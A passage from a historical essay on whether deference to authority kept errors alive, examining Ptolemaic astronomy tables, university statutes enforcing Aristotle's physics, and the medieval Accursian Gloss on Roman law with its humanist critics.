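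Both sets of tables shared an error. Ptolemy assumed that each planet moved around its epicycle at a constant speed. When Copernicus turned the outer planets' epicycles into the Earth's orbit, he kept the constant speed, although he let the other planets speed up as they approached the Sun. This put the Earth in the wrong place, which mattered most when Mars was close to the Earth.

Five degrees is ten times the width of the full Moon, so anyone who knew the stars near Mars could have noticed the error without a precise instrument. The error should have recurred about ten times between the compilation of the Alfonsine Tables and Tycho's observation. Yet Gingerich (2020) says in *Gallucci's pseudo Copernican equatorium, Venice, 1593* that it apparently went unnoticed for centuries.

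Tycho compared Ptolemy's theory with Copernicus's throughout his career. In his first comparison, in 1564, when he was seventeen, Ptolemy's was more accurate for Venus and Saturn, and Copernicus's for Mars and Jupiter. According to an essay in Inference that counts all the comparisons of longitude in his notebooks, the two theories did not remain tied.

| Object | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer |
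|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 |

The essay concludes that astronomers had a good observational reason to prefer Copernicus. But Tycho often observed on neighbouring nights, when the theory that was more accurate on one night would almost certainly be more accurate on the next, so the totals exaggerate the evidence. Ptolemy also predicted latitude more accurately for four of the five planets. Putting the Sun at the centre does not by itself improve a prediction. Copernicus had checked Ptolemy's figures against more recent observations, which may explain much of his advantage.

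### The myth of the extra epicycles

Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, recomputed the Alfonsine Tables to test the popular story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system collapsed. An edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave each planet forty to sixty epicycles by the thirteenth century, but Gingerich found only one for each outer planet, along with almost all of Ptolemy's original numbers. The daily positions he calculated from the tables over three centuries closely matched the predictions of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early sixteenth century. Ptolemy needed 15 circles to determine longitude, and Copernicus needed 18.

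Medieval astronomers would have had to compare their predictions with the sky to keep adding epicycles, but Gingerich found almost no recorded observations from before 1450. This was much truer of Latin Europe than of the Islamic world, where astronomers had observed a good deal and revised several of Ptolemy's numbers, especially for the Sun. The German astronomer Regiomontanus complained in a letter in the 1460s that ordinary astronomers treated whatever they found in books as divine and unchangeable. He was a reformer and may have exaggerated, but the errors for Mars suggest that he was at least partly right.

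Astronomers did make one addition that looks like deference to Ptolemy. He had compared his star positions with older ones and concluded that the stars shift by one degree a century relative to the equinoxes. The true rate is about one degree in 71 years, so after a thousand years his figure was about four degrees out. Gingerich writes that later astronomers preserved Ptolemy's slow rate by supposing an extra, variable motion, which they called trepidation. This was a reasonable inference, since the rate must have changed if the old and new observations were both sound, but it relied on Ptolemy's measurement, which was wrong.

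### Critics who kept the Earth still

Ptolemy's admirers criticised him openly. In the early eleventh century Ibn al-Haytham, a mathematician and physicist working in Cairo, wrote *Doubts Concerning Ptolemy*, which advised anyone seeking the truth to be suspicious of the ancients. He objected mainly to the equant. Ptolemy had accepted that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles, but the equant required a sphere to turn steadily about a point that was not its centre, which no sphere can do. Ibn al-Haytham argued that accurate predictions did not justify an impossible mechanism, and that the true arrangement was still to be found.

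Astronomers at the Maragha observatory in north-western Iran, founded in 1259, tried to reproduce the effect of the equant using only uniform circular motions. Their leader, Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, showed that when one circle rolls inside another twice its diameter, a point on the smaller circle moves back and forth along a straight line. With this device and others like it, they succeeded, in models that kept the Earth stationary. Ibn al-Shatir, in fourteenth-century Damascus, completed a set of models without the equant. Copernicus later used some of the same devices, and historians still debate how he came by them.

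These critics did not defer to Ptolemy, but they accepted Aristotle's principle of uniform circular motion, which led them to attack the equant, one of the most accurate parts of Ptolemy's theory. Duke writes in *The equant in India redux* that both these critics and Copernicus adjusted the equant to suit Aristotelian expectations, and that nobody significantly improved on it before Kepler.

Other critics objected to Ptolemy's theory of the Moon, which makes the Moon's distance vary by a factor of almost two. The Moon should therefore look nearly twice as wide at some times as at others, and anyone can see that it doesn't. Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, says that nobody knows why this discrepancy did not trouble Ptolemy, though it troubled Copernicus a great deal. Ibn al-Shatir had removed most of the variation before Copernicus.

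Regiomontanus made the same complaint about the planets, as Shank shows in *Regiomontanus's criticisms of Ptolemaic modeling in the Defensio Theonis*. He objected that Ptolemy's theory implied a 51-fold change in the apparent area of Mars, which nobody had seen. Ptolemy's theory was about right here. The distance to Mars does vary about sevenfold, but its disc is too small for the naked eye to measure. Without a telescope, a critic could not easily tell which mismatches with observation were errors in the theory.

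Copernicus was drawn to his Sun-centered theory by how much it explained, not by a need to fix bad predictions. In *Two Mythological Arguments*, published by Counterbalance, Gingerich writes that Copernicus knew the tables were wrong by a degree and a half for Saturn and two degrees for Mars, but never mentioned this as a reason for his theory. In the new arrangement, Mars appears to go backwards when the faster Earth overtakes it, which can happen only when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy knew that the backward motion always coincided with this position but could not explain why. The new arrangement also put the planets in order of speed, with the fastest nearest the Sun and the slowest farthest away.

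### Tycho, Kepler and the phases of Venus

Tycho looked for a measurement that would decide between the two theories. In Ptolemy's system Mars is always farther away than the Sun, while in Copernicus's it comes within about half the Sun's distance. A nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars between evening and morning, and in 1587 Tycho wrote to several colleagues that he had detected the shift. The apparent shift came from his own correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere. He had calculated this correction using the accepted distance to the Sun, an ancient figure that he took on trust and that was about twenty times too small. He discovered the mistake by deriving a separate correction for Jupiter, and then stopped mentioning the result.

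Tycho thought the Earth was too sluggish to move. In his system, the planets circle the Sun, and the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

Kepler, who joined Tycho in Prague in 1600, wanted physical causes as well as geometry. He thought that the Sun drove the planets, so the Earth ought to speed up when it came nearer the Sun, as the other planets did. His teacher Michael Maestlin advised him to leave physics alone. To test the idea, Kepler compared observations of Mars made 687 days apart, the time Mars takes to orbit the Sun. Mars was then back in the same place, but the Earth was 43 days short of two full orbits, so he had sightings of the same point from two positions and could work out where the Earth had been. He found that the Earth's orbit was only half as far off-centre as Copernicus had supposed. Gingerich calculates that this correction cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5°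 to about half a degree, before Kepler introduced the ellipse.

Kepler then tried to keep the orbit circular. Ptolemy had put the centre of the deferent exactly halfway to the equant, but Kepler let it lie anywhere on the line between the Sun and the equant. After at least seventy rounds of calculation, he placed it 61% of the way from the Sun. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) shows that the best position for predicting directions is 62.5%. Kepler's model matched Tycho's longitudes to within 2 arcminutes, but it gave the wrong distances to Mars. Moving the centre back to halfway corrected the distances but introduced the error of 8 arcminutes. No circle with an equant could give both the right directions and the right distances. Several ovals fitted as well as the ellipse, but Kepler chose the ellipse because it put the Sun at a focus, where he thought a physical cause belonged.

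In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so its sunlit side faces mostly away from us and it should never look more than a crescent. In late 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus went through a full set of phases like the Moon's, so it had to pass behind the Sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's, in which Venus also circles the Sun. A follower of Ptolemy could have put the Sun at the centre of Venus's epicycle without changing the planet's predicted direction, but that would have meant adopting part of Tycho's system.

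Galileo also knew the older astronomy well. In 2026 the historian Ivan Malara found a copy of the *Almagest* in Florence with marginal notes that he attributes to Galileo, according to CENL's *A Copy of Ptolemy's Almagest Annotated by Galileo Galilei* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Scholar Recognized the Inscriptions in the Margins of This Manuscript* dates the notes to about 1590, two decades before Galileo saw the phases of Venus.

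### Deference and satisfaction with a working model

Deference to Ptolemy explains little of why astronomers believed the Earth was stationary. Before the telescope, no observation ruled out his arrangement, and even the phases of Venus were consistent with Tycho's alternative, in which the Earth was also stationary. Authority did play a part, but it was mainly that of Aristotle, whose physics was taught in universities and made a moving Earth seem absurd.

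The equant lasted because it was useful. In the mid-seventeenth century, several astronomers who had accepted Kepler's ellipses still treated the empty focus as an exact equant. Moore and colleagues explain that Kepler's own rule gave a planet's position at a given time only through repeated approximation, while the equant made the calculation simple. These astronomers had already given up Ptolemy's circles and his motionless Earth, so they are unlikely to have kept the equant out of loyalty to him.

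The case that deference kept Ptolemy's errors in place is strongest for his numbers. The theory of trepidation kept one of them in use. Copernicus also measured the planets' orbits from the centre of the Earth's orbit instead of from the Sun, which made his theory of Mars worse. *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse* (Boccaletti, 2001) quotes Kepler's explanation that Copernicus wanted to shorten the calculations and avoid departing too far from Ptolemy.

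The errors for Mars only partly meet the three-part test. The evidence was available every 32 years, but astronomers did not discount it, because hardly any of them looked. Using tables for centuries without checking them is a kind of deference, although poor training also played a part. Gingerich thinks that European astronomers in 1464 were only just able to understand Ptolemy again. Respect for Ptolemy may well have delayed better numbers by several centuries. It probably delayed the discovery of the ellipse much less, since Kepler could not have found it without observations as good as Tycho's.

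## Aristotle's physics in university rules

Aristotle's physics made a moving Earth seem absurd, and European students learned it because university rules required it. Aristotle held that everything below the Moon is made of earth, water, air and fire, each of which moves up or down towards its natural place. A stone falls because its place is at the centre of the universe. Any other movement is forced, and stops soon after its cause stops acting. The heavens are made of a fifth substance, which moves in circles for ever. He also held that heavier bodies fall faster, that a vacuum is impossible and that the world had no beginning.

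Statutes, oaths and court rulings about Aristotle's works survive from 1210 to the end of the seventeenth century. The churchmen who issued the earliest ones wanted to keep his works out of the universities.

### From ban to set book

In 1210 a church council for the province of Sens, which included Paris, forbade anyone in Paris to read Aristotle's books on natural philosophy, or commentaries on them, "in public or secret". The penalty was excommunication, as Grant (2012) explains in *The Reception and Impact of Aristotelian Learning*. Five years later Robert de Courçon, the pope's legate, repeated the ban for the university's arts faculty, where students began. His decree, translated in *Rules of the University of Paris, 1215*, required the masters to lecture on Aristotle's logic but forbade lectures on his metaphysics, his natural philosophy, or even summaries of them.

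The ban covered only Paris. Around 1229 the masters of the new university at Toulouse advertised for scholars by promising that anyone who wanted to study nature closely could hear lectures on the books "forbidden at Paris". In 1231 Pope Gregory IX softened the ban, telling the Paris masters not to use the books until somebody had examined them and removed the errors. No corrected version ever appeared. By 1252 the English nation, one of the four groups of arts masters at Paris, expected its candidates to have heard lectures on *On the Soul*, one of Aristotle's works on nature.

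The *Statute of the Faculty of Arts of the University of Paris (1255)* opens with a complaint that some masters were rushing through their books. The faculty therefore set minimum times. A master who began on 1 October could not finish the *Physics* before 24 June, or *On Generation and Corruption* before 22 February. He had to spend at least two weeks on *On Memory* and one on *On Death and Life*. He could halve these times if he taught a book by itself, but if he finished early he risked a year's suspension from lecturing.

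The statute of 1255 controlled how long a master spent on Aristotle's *Physics* if he chose to teach it. It did not make Aristotle's physics compulsory, although historians often date the requirement to that year. In 1366, two cardinals explicitly required anyone seeking a licence to teach arts to have attended lectures on the *Physics*, *On the Heavens* and several other works on nature.

Masters were therefore teaching these books before any rule required them to, and probably while a rule still forbade it. Grant writes that both arts masters and theologians welcomed Aristotle so warmly that his opponents could not prevail. The rules cannot have created his authority, although they may have helped preserve it.

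### When Aristotle contradicted the Church

Masters who taught Aristotle had to obey two authorities that disagreed. In 1270 Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned thirteen propositions that philosophers had drawn from Aristotle and his commentators. The list in *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241* includes the claims that the world is eternal, that there was never a first man and that the soul dies with the body.

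In 1272 the arts masters swore to a statute of their own. A master who came to a passage that seemed to undermine the faith had to refute it, declare it false or skip it. If he decided a question against the faith, he had three days to retract before the faculty expelled him as a heretic. The masters also promised to leave purely theological questions alone. They justified this limit by quoting Aristotle, who had said that a non-geometer should not argue with a geometer.

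In 1277 Tempier condemned 219 propositions, a few of which concerned physics directly. He rejected the claims that God could not make more than one world and that God could not move the heavens in a straight line because this would leave a vacuum. Aristotle had argued that there can be only one world and no vacuum. Masters could still teach that neither happens naturally, but they had to allow that God could bring about either, which gave them a reason to think through cases that Aristotle had called impossible. Most masters went on accepting Aristotle's account of how nature ordinarily behaves, so the French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem seems to have greatly overstated the condemnation's importance when he dated the birth of modern science to it. Still, Tempier weakened Aristotle's authority on a few questions without offering any new evidence about nature.

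The oath of 1272 affected what teachers would say in public. In the fourteenth century the Paris master Jean Buridan reported that colleagues had blamed him for bringing theology into a discussion of the vacuum. He replied that the oath required it, because the question touched the faith and he had sworn to decide such questions in its favour. Luis Coronel, who discussed this reply between 1506 and 1511, asked what a loyal teacher should do if he found an argument against the Church's position that he could not refute. Coronel answered that the teacher should not present it to his students in public. Such an argument is a private signal, meaning evidence that others receive only if the person who has it reports it. If teachers followed Coronel's advice, students heard only the objections their teachers could answer.

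### How a curriculum keeps a doctrine in place

The ordinary rules about lectures probably did more than the threats to keep Aristotle in the curriculum. Courçon required a man to hear lectures for six years before giving any, and then to promise to lecture for at least two. The English nation wanted its candidates to have heard several of Aristotle's logical works two or three times. A new master had therefore spent much of his youth on Aristotle, and his first job was to teach the same books to younger students. His examiners had been trained in the same way. Anyone with a better account of falling bodies also could not fill a course that ran from October to June with one correct result.

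Students learned to argue as well as to listen. The rules of 1252 required a candidate to attend the masters' disputations for two years and to spend as long answering questions in class. In a disputation, one person raised objections to a thesis and another answered them. This must have made students good at finding difficulties in Aristotle, but equally good at resolving them.

In his 1585 commentary on Aristotle's *Ethics*, the Oxford teacher John Case used a typical method of answering objections, which was to draw a distinction. Aristotle placed courage between two vices, fear and boldness. Case imagines someone objecting that these are feelings, not vices, and replies that they are feelings when they come from a person's constitution but vices when they come from habit. This distinction may be sound, but a skilled disputant can find one to meet almost any objection, including an objection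 based on observation.

The Jesuits, a Catholic teaching order, built a three-year philosophy course around Aristotle's books in their *Ratio Studiorum* ("Plan of Studies") of 1599, which governed more than two hundred colleges. The professor was not to depart from Aristotle on anything important unless Aristotle conflicted with the faith or with what universities everywhere accepted. The rule made no exception for observations, so a professor who saw something that Aristotle had denied could not teach it without breaking the rule until the universities had accepted it. If those universities had similar rules, someone had to break them before the observation could be accepted.

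Some Jesuits did depart from Aristotle. Astronomers at the order's college in Rome confirmed Galileo's main telescopic discoveries in 1611, and many Jesuits later taught Tycho's system, which has none of the solid spheres that Aristotle thought carried the planets.

### What the rules leave out

Universities did not always enforce these rules. Coronel wrote that he had never taken the oath of 1272 and knew of no fellow student who had, so it had lapsed by the late fifteenth century. The cardinals of 1366 repeatedly forbade dispensations from the set books, which suggests that masters had been granting them. The English nation had openly reserved the right to grant them.

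Oxford's rules for astronomy prescribed an elementary textbook by either the thirteenth-century author Sacrobosco or the more recent Oronce Fine. In 1570 Henry Savile, a young master, instead took his students through Ptolemy's *Almagest* in the official lectures. He told them that people who knew only the elementary books mistook them for the whole of astronomy, and that Copernicus deserved immortal praise. The lectures made him locally famous.

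According to a popular story, Oxford fined bachelors and masters five shillings for every point on which they departed from Aristotle. Some versions date the fine to the fourteenth century, others connect it with Giordano Bruno, an Italian critic of Aristotle who lectured at Oxford in 1583, and few cite a statute. The closest match is a decree of 1586, reported by the seventeenth-century Oxford antiquary Anthony Wood, which required students to follow only Aristotle and his defenders in their disputations. It came after Bruno's visit and governed formal exercises, not private opinions. Oxford did impose fines, such as the shilling that a decree of 1566–67 charged lecturers for each lecture they missed. But without a dated text, the five-shilling fine is not reliable evidence of anything. Bruno's visit does not support it either, because the stated reason for stopping his lectures was that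 he seemed to have plagiarised another philosopher.

The rules also don't show whether a master who taught the *Physics* for nine months believed it or only wanted to keep his post.

### Was the physics simply good?

Perhaps masters taught Aristotle's physics because it worked. The physicist Rovelli (2015) argues in *Aristotle's Physics* that the physics lasted because it was a very good theory and for a long time nobody could find a better one. In his view, Aristotle described how things move in air or water, where people see them move.

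Consider a dense body falling through a fluid. Its weight *W* pulls it down. The fluid resists with a force *C*ρ*v*², where ρ is the fluid's density, *v* is the body's speed and *C* depends on the body's size and shape. (The fluid also buoys the body up slightly, which can be ignored here.) The body speeds up until the resistance equals its weight. From then on

*C*ρ*v*² = *W*, so *v* = √(*W*/*C*ρ).

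Once bodies reach this steady speed, the heavier of two with the same size and shape falls faster, and any body falls faster in a thinner fluid, as Aristotle said. His discussion implies that speed is proportional to *W*/ρ, so on this reading he missed only the square root. Rovelli concludes that Aristotle's physics approximates Newton's in the same sense that Newton's approximates Einstein's.

The formula does not hold while the body is still speeding up. Rovelli concedes that over a short drop a lead ball does not land in half the time of a ball half its weight, but he thinks this early phase is too brief in water, and too fast in air, to observe carefully.

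*Aristotle and Falling Objects*, a reply by a former physics teacher, objects that most everyday falls through air never get beyond the early phase. An acorn would eventually reach a steady speed of about 25 metres per second, but after falling 20 metres, roughly the height of an oak, it is moving at only 17. The rule can also be tested without measuring speeds, because Aristotle wrote in *On the Heavens* that a weight twice as heavy as another takes half as long to fall. The teacher's students dropped four balls from a window about 7 metres up and averaged their timings. The last two columns of the table give the times the other balls should have taken, calculated from the bowling ball's time.

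| Object | Mass | Measured time | If time is inversely proportional to weight | With the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling ball | 6,200 g | 1.17 s | 1.17 s | 1.17 s |
| Tennis ball | 59 g | 1.27 s | 2 min 3 s | 12 s |
| Golf ball | 45 g | 1.15 s | 2 min 41 s | 14 s |
| Imitation golf ball | 5 g | 1.64 s | 24 min | 41 s |

The last column is a little unfair to Rovelli, because he claims the square-root rule only for steady speeds and his constant depends on size. But Aristotle's proportion still fails when size is taken into account. By the teacher's figures, a lime weighs twenty times as much as an acorn, yet its steady speed is only one and a half times as great, because it is also three times as wide and meets more resistance.

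The reply is right that Aristotle's proportion between weight and speed was badly wrong. Anyone could have found this out by dropping two stones of different weights, and the philosopher John Philoponus had said so in the sixth century. But this does not settle why the rest of the physics survived. Aristotle also explained why a cart stops when the horse does and why wood sinks in air but rises in water, and he used the shadow on the Moon during eclipses to show that the Earth is round. People rarely abandon a system that covers so much because one of its formulas fails. The early history at Paris supports Rovelli on this point, since masters there took up the physics while the Church was trying to stop them.

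Rovelli's evidence that scientists felt free to ignore Aristotle is less helpful for the later period, because his main examples, Archimedes, Hipparchus and Ptolemy, lived about a thousand years or more before any university required the *Physics*.

### Aristotle in court

By the seventeenth century Aristotle had serious rivals, and some of his defenders turned to the law. In 1624 Antoine de Villon, Étienne de Clave and Jean Bitaud announced that they would publicly defend theses in Paris. The title of a study by Kahn (2002), *The condemnation of Antoine de Villon's and Étienne de Clave's theses*, indicates that their targets included the alchemist Paracelsus and the "cabalists" as well as Aristotle. The Parlement of Paris, a court of law, stopped the event, banished the three men from the city, and forbade anyone, on pain of death, to teach against the ancient and approved authors.

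In 1671 Louis XIV banned the teaching of Descartes, who had explained nature by the sizes, shapes and movements of particles rather than by Aristotle's natural places. One likely motive was religious. Catholic theologians used Aristotle's distinction between a thing's substance and its appearances to explain how bread could become the body of Christ while still looking like bread, and Descartes's account of matter made this difficult. *The Condemnations of Cartesian Natural Philosophy under Louis XIV (1661–1691)* gives more weight to the Jesuits' quarrels with their rivals and to a fear that Descartes's followers were becoming a party that threatened the unity of the kingdom. If so, the king's reasons for protecting Aristotle's place in the universities had little to do with whether people believed his physics.

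The University of Paris also planned to ask the Parlement to forbid the teaching of any principles but Aristotle's. Alboit (1994), in *L'Arrêt burlesque de Boileau, Gui Patin et l'Académie Lamoignon*, describes how the plan failed. The court's president, Guillaume de Lamoignon, told the satirist Nicolas Boileau that he would have to grant the request. Boileau and some friends, including the playwright Jean Racine, quickly wrote a mock ruling. It orders teachers to follow Aristotle, without obliging them to read him. It also forbids the blood to circulate, commands the heart to remain the origin of the nerves, and orders everyone to believe this "notwithstanding all experience to the contrary". One of the friends, a clerk of the court, is said to have slipped it among the papers awaiting Lamoignon's signature. Lamoignon noticed and laughed, and the university, probably afraid of looking ridiculous,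 never submitted its request.

Boileau's joke about the heart closely resembles Galileo's story of the dissection in Venice, and both are caricatures by opponents. But Boileau did not have to exaggerate much about the blood. In 1670, 42 years after Harvey's book, Gui Patin, a former dean of the Paris medical faculty, presided over a thesis that denied that blood circulates.

Ridicule stopped one petition, but the bans continued. The University of Angers condemned Descartes's philosophy in 1675, and the University of Caen did so in 1678. Alboit dates the king's official ban to 1685, though this may have been a renewal of the 1671 order. In 1691 the Paris arts faculty had to reject a list of propositions drawn partly from Descartes. The authorities probably kept repeating the bans because teachers were not obeying them. Edmond Pourchot, a follower of Descartes, was rector of the University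 of Paris from 1692 to 1694, and one of his theses provoked a condemnation in 1699.

### How Aristotle left the curriculum

Universities gave up Aristotle's physics once they had something else to teach, and much of the new material came from outside them. Descartes never held a university post. Galileo left his chair at Padua in 1610 to work for the ruler of Florence, and Kepler did his work on Mars for the emperor in Prague. Scientific societies later gave such people somewhere to report their results. In Paris in the 1660s, Jacques Rohault gave weekly public lectures on Descartes's physics, with experiments. Louis XIV banned Descartes's ideas from the university in 1671, but the next year he set up a public course on the circulation of the blood at the royal botanical garden, where the medical faculty could not prevent it.

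A university could add a subject by creating a new chair, without first settling arguments about the old subjects. In 1619 Savile endowed professorships of geometry and astronomy at Oxford. He required the astronomy professor to teach Copernicus alongside Ptolemy, so students could learn about a moving Earth while still preparing for disputations on Aristotle.

Students could also leave Aristotle behind on their own. Isaac Newton, who entered Cambridge in 1661, began taking notes on the usual Aristotelian textbooks but did not finish them. Further on in the same notebook, he started new notes on questions he had met in Descartes and other recent writers.

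Most teachers, however, needed a replacement they could teach as a course. In 1671 Rohault published his lectures as a systematic textbook, which a master could teach from beginning to end as his predecessors had taught the *Physics*. Samuel Clarke, a young Cambridge graduate, published a Latin edition with his own notes in 1697, and Cambridge adopted it. This replaced some of Aristotle's errors with some of Descartes's, since Rohault taught that whirlpools of fine matter carry the planets around the Sun. In later editions Clarke used more and more of the notes to correct the text from Newton's physics, so this time students could read the correction in a footnote within about forty years of the textbook's publication.

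## The Accursian Gloss and its humanist critics

Roman law depended heavily on the writings of jurists, legal experts who advised litigants and magistrates. By 426, the last of the great jurists had been dead for almost two centuries. That year, a law issued in the name of the Roman emperor Valentinian III, which historians call the Law of Citations, gave authority to five jurists: Gaius, Papinian, Paul, Ulpian and Modestinus. Blackhurst explains in *The Impact of Juristic Writings on the Intellectual Development of Roman Law* that a judge had to follow the majority opinion among the five, or Papinian's opinion if there was no majority.

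Suppose a horse dies after its sale but before delivery, and the buyer and seller disagree about who bears the loss. If Gaius, Paul and Ulpian had put the loss on the buyer, and Papinian and Modestinus had put it on the seller, the buyer would lose by three to two. If Modestinus had written nothing on the question and Gaius had agreed with Papinian, the count would be two against two, and the seller would lose because Papinian's view prevailed in a tie. The judge would not have to consider anyone's reasons in either case.

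The historian W. W. Buckland thought this the lowest point of Roman jurisprudence. The five jurists' opinions were not fully independent, since Modestinus had been Ulpian's pupil. Watson (1966) notes in *The Law of Citations and Classical Texts in the Post-Classical Period* that litigants could also use older jurists whom the five had cited, provided that someone compared manuscripts to confirm the wording, a check the law did not require for the five themselves.

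### The Digest and its 97,000 notes

A century later the emperor Justinian effectively abolished this rule. His minister Tribonian led a commission that arranged extracts from the jurists' books by subject. Their Digest came into force as a statute in 533, so a sentence that Ulpian had written as an opinion was now law. The compilers could change the wording, and where jurists had disagreed they sometimes kept only one side. Justinian declared that the collection contained no contradictions. He also banned commentaries on it, allowing little more than literal Greek translations and lists of parallel passages.

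The ban did not last. From about 1100, teachers at Bologna lectured on the Digest and wrote explanatory notes, or glosses, in its margins, until the notes got in the way of the text. Accursius, who began teaching there in 1220, sorted through them and combined 97,000 into a single commentary on all of Justinian's law, according to the University of Bologna's *Accursius (Accursio)*. He finished around 1230, and for centuries lawyers treated his Gloss as the official interpretation.

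The HET Website quotes an old saying that what the Gloss does not recognise, the court does not recognise. In practice this meant judges ignored the parts of Justinian's law that had no notes, such as the passages in Greek. But the saying came from lawyers, not from a statute, so it is better evidence of what lawyers expected than of what every judge did.

Some jurists attacked the Gloss almost at once. Guido Rossi (2019), in *Representation and Ostensible Authority in Medieval Learned Law*, repeats a story that Guido de Cumis criticised it while Accursius was examining him for his doctorate. Cumis told his students about another candidate who had done the same. Accursius was so angry that the candidate failed, gave up law and became a Franciscan.

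Giovanni Rossi (2023), in *Note sulla fortuna del 'Codex Iustinianus' e le vicende dei 'Tres Libri'*, writes that the medieval jurists took Justinian at his word. They treated all passages as equally binding, and neither knew nor wanted to know about the men who had written them. If two passages conflicted, the jurists had to find a distinction that let both stand, much as John Case did when he defended Aristotle at Oxford. They could not answer that one passage was older or that a compiler had made a mistake.

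### The slave who became praetor

One short passage of the Digest occupied lawyers for centuries. In it, Ulpian discusses Barbarius Philippus, a runaway slave who stood for election at Rome and served as praetor, a magistrate in charge of justice. A slave could not legally hold the office, so Ulpian considered whether all of Barbarius's official acts were void, which would have harmed people who had brought their cases to him. He thought that none of the acts should be set aside. He wrote that this was the more humane view, and that the Roman people could have given the office to a slave and would have freed Barbarius if they had known he was one.

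Medieval cities elected many officials, and the same problem arose whenever an appointment turned out to be invalid. Accursius assumed that Barbarius's acts could be valid only if his appointment was, so he looked for ways to defend the appointment. In the fourteenth century, Baldus de Ubaldis instead adapted what Pope Innocent IV had written about bishops who were secretly heretics. Baldus distinguished the office from the person holding it, and argued that acts done through the office could be valid towards outsiders even if its holder had no right to it.

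Later lawyers no longer understood why Innocent and Baldus had made the matter so complicated. Guido Rossi shows how these lawyers simplified it into the maxim *error communis ius facit*, "common error makes law". Under this maxim, if people generally believe someone is an official, that person's official acts are valid. Rossi concludes that the modern doctrine of the de facto officer, which protects people who relied on an invalidly appointed official, grew out of this misunderstanding.

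The maxim concerns mistakes of fact, such as taking a slave for a citizen, but its history shows that a mistake about a text can also make law. If judges apply a mistaken reading of Ulpian for long enough, people rely on it when they make contracts and bring lawsuits, and it becomes the rule they live under. Nothing similar could happen in anatomy, where the lower jaw remained one bone however many professors taught that it was two.

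What Ulpian meant can therefore differ from what the law now is. A historian may be right that the courts have misread Ulpian, but a lawyer who advises a client to rely on the original meaning will be wrong about the law, and the client will probably lose. The three-part test for blaming authority works for the historian's claim, because evidence can show whether it is true. It does not settle whether judges who learn of a misreading ought to abandon it.

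### How Accursius misread the passage

Ulpian asked whether the things that Barbarius *edixit* and *decrevit* were void. According to Guido Rossi, Accursius took *edixit* to mean giving judgment between the parties to a case, and *decrevit* to mean issuing edicts.

Correcting this requires knowing what a praetor did. Blackhurst describes the praetor's edict as a notice on wooden boards outside his office, which told citizens what legal procedures they could use. *Edicere* is the ordinary Latin verb for publishing such a notice. *Decernere* means to decide, and here refers to the praetor's rulings in particular cases. Accursius had therefore reversed the two meanings. He could have noticed this without any new source. His explanation of *decrevit* uses the noun *edicta*, although the related verb *edixit* is only two words away in the text. An earlier passage of the Digest also says that magistrates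 published edicts so that citizens would know in advance what law the magistrates would apply.

This mistake did no practical harm, because Ulpian upheld both kinds of act. Another mistake affected the argument more. Ulpian called Barbarius *praetor designatus*, meaning he had been elected but had not yet taken office. Medieval jurists missed this, even though they argued at length about how he had come into the office. Guido Rossi writes that nobody noticed until Salmasius, a seventeenth-century French scholar, about four hundred years after the Gloss.

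A third misreading led medieval jurists to bring in an irrelevant Roman statute, which punished people who sought magistracies or priesthoods by corrupt means. Roman priesthoods were political prizes, and Julius Caesar spent a fortune to become chief priest. The jurists took the word for priesthood to mean a bishopric, so they compared Barbarius's election with the purchase of church offices.

Accursius made these errors because he, like his predecessors, read Roman institutions as if they were medieval ones, not because he deferred to somebody else's mistake. Deference better explains why later jurists repeated his readings, although most of them also knew too little Roman history to see the problem.

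### Valla, Poliziano, Budé and Alciato

The people who did know Roman history and literature were mostly outside the law faculties. In 1433 Lorenzo Valla, who taught rhetoric at Pavia, wrote a furious letter against Bartolus of Sassoferrato, the most admired jurist of the previous century. Valla claimed that a local lawyer had ranked even Bartolus's shortest treatise, on coats of arms, above anything by Cicero. He called Bartolus, Accursius and Baldus geese who had replaced the swans, the ancient jurists, and he blamed Justinian for destroying the ancient jurists' books. His serious argument was that nobody could interpret the Roman jurists without mastering their Latin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lorenzo Valla* reports that he had to flee Pavia that year because he had angered the jurists.

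Valla, who later exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery, was right about the Latin but chose a poor target. In *Regulating heraldry and insignia*, Ramsay calls Valla's letter overblown and notes that it is almost twice as long as the treatise. Valla mocked Bartolus's rule that an animal on a banner should face the staff, but he seems to have known little about heraldry. It is also uncertain whether Bartolus wrote the treatise. In *Lorenzo Valla's Critique of Jurisprudence, the Discovery of Heraldry*, Mackenzie (2020) says that a team of legal historians has questioned its authenticity.

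Later in the century, Angelo Poliziano, a Florentine poet and scholar, took a more patient approach, comparing printed copies of the Digest with a manuscript in Florence. *Errores en el "Codex Florentinus"* (Bartol Hernández, 2014) describes it as the oldest and most complete manuscript of the Digest, but shows that it has errors of its own. Poliziano trusted it too much because he believed it was one of Justinian's official copies, but it contains abbreviations, which Justinian had forbidden.

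Lelio Torelli, a Florentine lawyer, later found that two leaves near the end of the Florentine manuscript are in the wrong order. Every other surviving manuscript has the text in that same order, and separate scribes are unlikely to have made the same swap by chance. Antonio Agustín therefore argued in *Emendationes et Opiniones* (1543) that all the other manuscripts descended from the Florentine one, as *Vestigia Doctorum Virorum* explains. If so, a hundred later copies that agreed on a reading were no better evidence for it than one. Modern editors qualify this slightly, because someone seems to have corrected an ancestor of the later copies from another source.

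In 1508 the French scholar Guillaume Budé published notes on the first twenty-four books of the Digest. He also attacked the medieval jurists, but his criticisms were more about language than law. Andrea Alciato, who had trained as a lawyer, published notes in 1515 on the last three books of Justinian's Code, a collection of emperors' laws. Giovanni Rossi dates the beginning of legal humanism from these notes. Alciato also defended the jurists against some of Valla's criticisms. Until then, the philologists and the lawyers had each had only part of the knowledge needed to correct the text.

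### Why many courts kept the Gloss

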